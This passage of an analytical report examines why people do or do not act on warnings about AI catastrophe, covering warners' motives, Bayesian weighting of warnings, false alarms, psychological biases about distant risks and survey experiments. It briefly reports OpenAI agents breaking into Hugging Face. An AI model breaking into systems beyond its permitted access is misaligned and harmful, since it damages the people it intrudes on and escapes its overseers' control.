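The argument that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms is about which risks should come first. Even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to disbelieve the warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor are careful to make their claim conditional, saying that if AI is normal technology, present harms matter far more than catastrophic ones. Anyone who uses the distraction argument to set the warnings aside therefore also needs a reason to think that the danger is small or that the proposed precautions are useless.

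### What the warners gain

A company that says its product could end humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A commentary in Quartz argues that extreme predictions are useful to the industry because "they justify extreme responses", such as huge investments. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. The timing of Anthropic's public share sale encouraged such suspicions. The sale raised $81 billion in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A month earlier, Senator Bernie Moreno had accused Dario Amodei of an alarmist approach ahead of the sale, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

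Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that Anthropic can afford mandatory tests and complicated paperwork but a ten-person start-up cannot, so rules written for a company of Anthropic's size would act as "barriers to entry".

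One reason given for doubting the warnings is that they are mainly sales talk, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) finds that people with nothing to sell are no less worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Bengio became an activist without having a major AI company to promote, and Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. His stake does not make him wrong, but it shows that money can also give people a reason to play down a danger, as tobacco and energy companies did for years.

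Some people risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Alexander is not neutral about this, as he co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. Still, it is hard to see how either resignation could have been meant to raise a company's share price.

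In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, so he did not invent the risk to sell shares. But a sincere belief can later become profitable, and he may now find this one easier to hold than he would if it were bad for business.

Someone who sincerely fears AI can still propose rules that suit their own company, so people have to judge the charge of regulatory capture by looking at the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no AI company to protect, also think that licences and limits on open models would concentrate the market. But in November 2026 Amodei proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match, as Ortutay reports. Such a rule would affect the most advanced developers first, including his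 own company. Whether it also hurt start-ups would depend on where lawmakers set the thresholds and who paid for the tests.

### Warnings from people who keep building

People judge a warning partly by what the speaker does. When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe but keeps building, listeners may infer that the speaker finds the danger tolerable. They may reasonably trust the speaker's actions over the warning, since building costs billions of dollars and would endanger the speaker too if the warning were right. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this point about Amodei, who is "very concerned about all this" but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that the concern may be genuine but observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he deplores.

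Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. If he believes all this, he can consistently fear AI and keep building it. But a leader who was not afraid would also keep building it, so listeners cannot tell from his conduct alone whether he is afraid.

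A sacrifice can help to distinguish a sincere warning from an insincere one, because an insincere speaker would not make it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares went up, and if investors reward a delay, an insincere company might delay too. Amodei could not have been certain of that reward beforehand, and losing six weeks is a real setback in a race. So the delay is some evidence that he means what he says, though weaker evidence than a resignation that costs someone a fortune.

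### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motives matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then hears a warning. How far the warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it is not.

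| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Gains somewhat from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% |

In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 100, and the speaker would warn in 90 of those. The speaker would also warn in 540 of the 900 safe situations. Of the 630 warnings, 90 would therefore be correct, which is about 14 per cent, or one in seven. The speaker who loses by warning would warn in only 30 of the 100 dangerous situations and 27 of the 900 safe ones, so slightly more than half of those 57 warnings would be correct.

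The first row describes a listener who thinks the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true. This listener should ignore the warning and stay at 10 per cent. Dropping to 5 per cent would make sense only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, though people often talk as if a self-interested warning were evidence of safety.

The third row makes resignations look very persuasive, but the 3 per cent may be too low, because AI companies employ thousands of people and sincere people make mistakes. If 5,000 people work at such companies and one in a thousand would wrongly become alarmed enough to quit, about five will quit even if there is nothing to fear. Listeners therefore need to consider how many people resigned out of all those who could have. Warnings also overlap when they come from colleagues who have seen the same data and talked to each other,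 so the 1,200 signatures on the July letter are much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent judgements would be.

A speaker's motives matter less when the speaker offers evidence that other people can check. AI companies have sometimes made their warnings easier to doubt by withholding evidence. Anthropic commissioned METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio notes that the published version left out the evidence METR had found most useful, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that competitors might learn from it. Outsiders must rely on METR's word and on Anthropic's reason for the removal.

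### Past alarms and false alarms

People have often been too alarmed about new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention gives two examples from the early internet. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of how to make a bomb. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

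In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, and that this had not happened. Even Alexander, who defends Amodei's sincerity, describes him in his years at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the company's work. The models of that time now seem harmless. That history makes it more likely that Amodei means what he says, but it also gives some reason to think he raises the alarm too easily.

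The historical record is more mixed than these examples suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely, and computer worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage before defences improved. Criminals do use encryption, as the officials who wanted to restrict it warned, although restricting it was the wrong remedy. Some alarms look false afterwards only because people acted on them in time. A listener who counts past alarms also has to decide which ones resemble AI, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

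A separate worry is that false alarms make people stop listening to warnings. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and roughly three in four are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates, controlling for storm strength and other influences. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They concluded that people who had lived through more false alarms were slower to protect themselves, although they had measured casualties, not behaviour.

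Researchers who asked people directly got less consistent results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Joseph Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people who thought false alarms were common were as likely to act as those who thought they were rare, which is odd if disappointment with past warnings is the cause. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

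Applying either result to AI would be rash. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, and residents experience many of them. Most warnings about AI have no deadline, and those that do are rarely definite. Coxon wrote that people building these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that statement will not have been false if humanity survives past 2030. Listeners therefore cannot reliably work out a false-alarm rate for AI warnings, and may rely on their general impression of the people giving them.

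### Telling reasonable doubt from motivated doubt

Doubt is motivated when a person holds it because it is convenient, regardless of the evidence. A motivated doubter can be right and can use the same arguments as a careful one, so we can tell them apart only by how their doubts vary over time and across cases.

One way to judge doubters is by whether they say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well by this measure. They named recursive self-improvement as the development most likely to prove them wrong, and after the incidents of 2026 they listed what they had got wrong. It would look worse if a critic said that AI could not do research, saw it begin to do research, and then gave a new reason for being just as confident.

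Another test of these doubts is whether people apply the same standard to claims they like and claims they dislike. Someone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he owns part of an AI company should be equally wary of LeCun's reassurance. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. An investor who believes that figure but calls the warnings hype trusts the company's claims about how powerful AI will become only when those claims imply a profit.

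Doubters' attitudes to precautions that impose little burden can also indicate their motives. A person who thinks catastrophe unlikely and fears heavy-handed regulation can still support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Opposing even these measures suggests a motive other than doubt about the size of the risk, but that motive could as easily be a general dislike of regulation as a financial interest.

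The most direct test of whether financial interests shape views on AI risk would follow the same people as their interests changed. If engineers became less worried after joining an AI company and more worried after selling their shares, with no new evidence in between, their financial stake would be the likely cause. Researchers could also test people who warn about AI risk, to see whether they become more alarmed when their income starts to depend on alarm about AI.

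## How people judge risks that are distant, unfamiliar and very large

People can accept a warning, have no financial reason to doubt it, and still give it little weight. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for why this happens when a harm lies in the future, has never happened before or would affect billions of people. Most of their evidence comes from studies of money, health, disasters and climate change, and few of the experiments were about AI. One of the best-known results largely disappeared when other researchers repeated the work.

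### How much a future harm counts

Discounting means giving a future harm or benefit less weight because it comes later. In the standard model, people discount at a constant yearly rate r, so a harm t years away has a weight of 1/(1+r)^t. At 5 per cent a year, a harm keeps 61 per cent of its weight after 10 years, 23 per cent after 30 and under 1 per cent after 100.

Many people also seem to give extra weight to the immediate present, which is called present bias. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. People were far more impatient about the first month than about the years that followed.

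A common formula for how people discount the future gives the present a weight of 1 and a time t years away a weight of β × δ^t. The factor δ reduces the weight by the same proportion each year, and β reduces it once for anything that isn't immediate. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, a harm ten years away has 0.7 × 0.95^10, or about 42 per cent, of the weight it would have now.

| Harm happens in | Steady discounting, 5% a year | With present bias (β = 0.7, δ = 0.95) |
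|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 42% |
| 30 years | 23% | 15% |
| 100 years | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Present bias mainly affects when people act. Suppose a precaution takes 10 units of effort and prevents 20 units of harm ten years later. With β and δ as above, the benefit counts as only 8.4 today, so the precaution doesn't seem worth the effort. But if people consider taking it next year, the effort is also in the future and counts as about 6.7, while the benefit still counts as about 8. They sincerely plan to act next year, but when next year comes, the effort counts as 10 again and the benefit as 8.4, so they put it off. Without present bias, the benefit would count as 12 today, and they would act at once.

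The evidence for present bias is substantial, and other researchers have found the same pattern as Thaler. But when economists tested 413 Danish adults in 2009, they estimated an average discount rate of 9 per cent a year and found no sign of the β penalty.

Discounting could explain why people neglect a danger a century away, but it doesn't explain well why they neglect one that the people giving the warnings expect within a decade. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton as expecting AGI between 2028 and 2030 and Demis Hassabis between 2030 and 2035. These dates are for the technology, and a disaster could come later or never. Still, a harm ten years away keeps about half its weight in either column of the table.

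How much a distant harm matters to people depends partly on how steeply they discount the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of 33 per cent a year, though the estimates varied enormously. At that rate, a harm ten years away would keep only 6 per cent of its weight. But people usually discount large amounts less than small ones, and losses less than gains, so a rate taken from experiments with modest rewards probably exaggerates how steeply they would discount a catastrophe.

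Questions about saving lives are closer to the case of AI. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households and asked people to choose between a programme that would save lives immediately and one that would save lives later. The median respondent considered saving one person today equivalent to saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years, which implies yearly discount rates of about 7 and 4 per cent. Even a large disaster 25 years away would not be negligible at the first of these rates. One that killed 800 million people in 2051 would count for as much as one that killed more than 130 million now.

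Perhaps people don't believe AI will become dangerous as soon as those warning about it expect. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two older surveys in which most people who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. Someone who still thinks so will give the danger almost no weight today. But that person disagrees with the warning about timing, and discounting the future less would hardly change their mind.

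### When a higher risk makes people less patient

Growiec and Prettner argue that believing a warning about extinction can weaken the motive to prevent it. In their model, selfish people discount next year's consumption because they might die, or humanity might go extinct, before they can enjoy it. If people care about their descendants as much as themselves and the population is stable, individual deaths no longer add to this discount because children replace those who die, but the risk of extinction still does because it would leave no descendants. People therefore value the future less when they think extinction is more likely.

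If someone raises their estimate of M from 0.1 to 2 per cent a year, a benefit 30 years away falls from 97 to 55 per cent of its full weight. They then have less reason to save, plant trees or pay for slow scientific research, including research that might prevent extinction.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. They can support the measure and revise their estimate of M back down, which makes them patient again. This exception is broad, since anyone who asks for a pause or for safety research thinks it will lower the risk. The paradox therefore applies mainly to people who are convinced of the danger and think nothing will help. It is also weaker over short periods. In the example, a benefit ten years away would still have 82 per cent of its weight.

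In the same economists' other model, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up a substantial share of all consumption to avoid even a tiny risk of extinction. This fits the exception, because the planner is certain that the sacrifice will make people safer. Both results are mathematical and don't show how people behave. To test the paradox, researchers could check whether people who become more afraid of AI start to save less, and whether the effect depends on whether they think the danger can be reduced.

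### Risks without a remembered example

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists of men's and women's names. Each list had fewer names of one sex, but those names were more famous. Most listeners wrongly thought the list had more names of that sex, because they could remember more of them. Other researchers have since replicated this result.

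This suggests that people will neglect catastrophes of a kind that has never happened. Schubert and colleagues describe this argument for new kinds of risk in general. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, includes a version in which the absence of past catastrophe "breeds complacency". The idea is plausible, but its supporters have borrowed it from other subjects and have not tested it on AI.

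*Why They Disagree* also includes an argument for the opposite effect, that a century of stories about robot uprisings has made a machine takeover seem like the natural next step. The truck driver Ron Theusch thought of *Terminator*. Fictional examples can come to mind as easily as real ones, so availability could make people overestimate some dangers from AI and underestimate others.

Surveys suggest that most people can imagine human extinction. In 2022, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to die out within 100 years (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). The median answer was 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent that a separate survey had found among specialists in extinction risk. In China, the median answer was 15 per cent. These estimates cover every cause, including nuclear war, and many people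 are bad at judging probabilities. Still, people who dismissed any event they could not remember happening would have answered close to zero.

Availability may better explain estimates of smaller disasters. The public thought these disasters much less likely than experts did, and hardly anyone can remember one caused by AI. But experts also know more about how AI systems fail, which would produce the same gap.

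### Danger that feels far away

Psychological distance is the sense that something is remote from oneself in time, place, social connection or likelihood. According to Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal level theory, people think about remote things more abstractly. If so, a warning about the 2030s might bring to mind a vague idea of "risk", while a warning about tomorrow brings to mind particular people getting hurt.

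In their original 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose the abstract description more often. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about 74 per cent of the time.

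Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project in 27 countries and regions. The difference shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers the 74 per cent to about 52, where chance would give 50. They found almost no effect for distance in space or for unlikely events. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once they adjusted for how positive the descriptions sounded. Another team repeated 20 published experiments on the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

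A critical commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak ways of making events seem distant. Its reanalysis and new experiment both show an effect of time. Time may have some effect, but the original experiment was too small to show how much. An effect close to the new estimate could not explain why people ignore a warning.

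The theory is about how abstractly people think, and people could fail to act on distant dangers even if the theory is wrong. Researchers have studied that possibility most closely for climate change. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people think climate change is already happening, and close to home. They also found that people who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead people to act.

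Other results are more favourable to the idea. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing views on climate change. Making the problem feel closer strengthened belief in the threat the most, but making people feel connected to future generations did the most to increase support for climate policies.

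*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how close people felt to two less familiar policy problems. Some participants used an AI writing tool to imagine their own lives after cuts to science funding for training medical specialists, or after a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same topic, or used the tool to write about something unrelated. Those who imagined their own lives felt closer to both problems than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where this exercise did not clearly raise support more than unrelated writing did.

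These results suggest that a danger can feel close without people wanting anything done about it. None of them concerns the risk of an AI catastrophe. AI itself probably doesn't feel remote to most people, since more than a billion use it and many fear for their jobs, but the disaster that the warnings describe may still feel remote to them.

### Very large numbers of victims

People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. In an experiment in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People told that 2,000 birds were dying offered an average of $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. In other surveys people have offered more when more was at stake, though rarely in proportion.

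Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent, which amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The same people had put the actual chance at 5 per cent, or 400 million expected deaths, and most of them did not think that was high enough to make preventing extinction the highest priority.

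In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This comparison made the size of the larger disaster more obvious, and the median likelihood of extinction that they required fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare and education, they favoured preventing extinction no more than other participants did. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size also made no difference to their priorities, although it lowered their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

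People don't seem to set priorities by multiplying probabilities by deaths, and better estimates of either might not change how they rank extinction risk. The wording of a question has more effect. When asked about extinction risk alone, 63 per cent of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority. In another survey, people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking may reflect a moral belief that people suffering now should come first, rather than a failure to grasp large numbers. The surveys and experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and mentioned AI only as one possible cause, if at all.

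### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

Many philosophers who work on extinction think it would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future. To test whether other people agree, Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. They then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. People should choose the first if they care mainly about the number of deaths and the second if they care mainly about humanity's future.

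Only 23 per cent of the British participants thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse. Other groups answered altered versions of the question, and an American sample gave a similar pattern:

| Version of the question | Britain: final step is worse | United States: final step is worse |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
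| With a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a long, very happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

The share of people who thought the final step was worse rose when the scenario involved less immediate human death, though the rise for the sterility version in the American sample could have been due to chance. The share also rose after a single reminder about the long term, which suggests that many people had not considered it. Oxford students gave broadly similar answers to the two versions they saw. Without any prompting, 24 of 28 people already devoted to preventing extinction thought the final step was worse.

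Schubert and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why society spends so little on preventing extinction, though someone who thinks extinction is hardly worse than the death of 80 per cent of humanity still has an overwhelming reason to prevent both. Their results also help to explain why some warnings persuade the people who give them more than the people who hear them. The speaker may be thinking of thousands of future generations while the listeners are thinking of the people alive today. The questions did not say what caused the catastrophe, so it is unclear whether people would answer differently if the cause were AI, which might outlast humanity.

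### Competing worries

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber and colleagues reported that Argentine farmers who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. If this is generally true, a war or a rise in prices could make people worry less about AI.

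The COVID-19 pandemic was a large natural test of whether people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about a new danger reduces concern about others. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than the virus. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes other research in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool with the possibility that worry spreads from one danger to another.

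In the experiments that Swoboda and colleagues describe, reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. This is the closest evidence for AI, and it counts against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. However, newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so competition for attention could keep AI a low priority even if nobody became less afraid of it.

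### Feeling safe and feeling powerless

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates', and on average they thought they were less likely to suffer the bad ones. Researchers have often found the same pattern, but they disagree about how much of it is a mistake. If one person in ten will get a certain disease, the other nine may have good grounds for thinking their risk is below average.

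People also more often expect climate change to harm others than themselves, according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*. They could think the same way about losing a job to AI or falling victim to an AI cyberattack. The comparison doesn't fit extinction well, because extinction would kill everyone. People could instead be too optimistic about humanity as a whole, but Weinstein's experiment did not measure that, and a median estimate of 5 per cent is not obviously too optimistic.

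A sense of powerlessness seems more relevant. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, 92 per cent said yes. Other participants rated how much different groups could do on a scale from 1 to 7, giving governments 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and typical individual citizens 3.0. People apparently think the risk can be reduced, but not by them. Theusch said much the same about AI.

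Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, and they did not test whether people who feel powerless do less. They also note that someone may agree the risk can be reduced and still doubt that anyone knows how. People can feel powerless without misjudging their situation, since one citizen's letter or vote will rarely change what a frontier developer does. This feeling could explain why so many worried people do nothing about AI, but not why executives and officials, who have far more influence, don't do more.

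## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

People randomly chosen to see a warning tend to report slightly more worry about AI immediately afterwards than people who did not see it. There is less evidence that warnings increase support for particular policies, and hardly any that they lead people to take substantial action, such as giving money, contacting a representative or changing their vote.

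Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence, because someone can decide that AI is dangerous without wanting a pause, or want a pause without telling a politician.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

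Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points. After Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run, that rise could have been due to chance.

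Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the first experiment, it seemed to raise ratings of present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same kind of correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. They reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

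Participants answered immediately after reading, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasted a day. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their main article gives no results for those questions. The article provides good evidence of a small, immediate change in belief, but it does not show what people did afterwards.

### Which messages people find compelling

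Participants in the third experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Some campaigners conclude that warnings should start with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

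Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works, because there was no control group and participants didn't have to take any action. The themes would be ranked from first to last whether all 18 messages made people more active or none did. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme might therefore produce little political action.

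Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate the danger to. The survey did not test these explanations, and one result fits the first poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern death on a huge scale, did better than those about inequality or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues note that news about global security may have helped. People may also take mass death more seriously when they can picture how it would happen.

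Campaigners may be able to warn about present and future dangers together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one story that appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. However, the dials record whether people like a message, and they may like it because they already agree with it.

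### Longer arguments and newcomers

A headline or a one-line message leaves out the reasoning behind a warning. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then spent about 50 minutes answering a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event to a question about the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

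Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023 in answer to a slightly different question. There was no control group, and people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who co-wrote the book.

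An earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, used a similar design with a more ordinary audience. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and showed each a news article or video about the danger. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the material and how much from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

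At Harvard, people who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These groups are small, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to imagine their own lives after cuts to science funding. Compared with reading an expert's story, this exercise raised support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations among people unfamiliar with the issue and hardly at all among the rest. If warnings about AI follow the same pattern, they will persuade fewer people as the arguments become better known.

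### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

Soon after the 2023 extinction statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans and found that 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words. Two researchers sorted the replies of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and could put a reply in more than one.

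| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was about ranking, the third of the four steps, and some of the people who raised it accepted that AI was a risk. The statement's wording probably encouraged this objection, since it put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison many people found excessive. Among people younger than the median age, 43 per cent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of older people. Climate change came up often.

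Many people also seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction. One wrote that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. That reasoning was weak even in 2023, because precautions can take years to prepare, and the observation behind it is now out of date. Some of these people may have changed their minds since.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people do not always know why they disagree with something, so correcting the reason they give might not persuade them. The sample was also not representative of the country. But very few respondents dismissed the danger as science fiction, though this reaction is often supposed to be the main obstacle.

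### From belief to action

The most informative experiment on policy and action concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three groups each read a different statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

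In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
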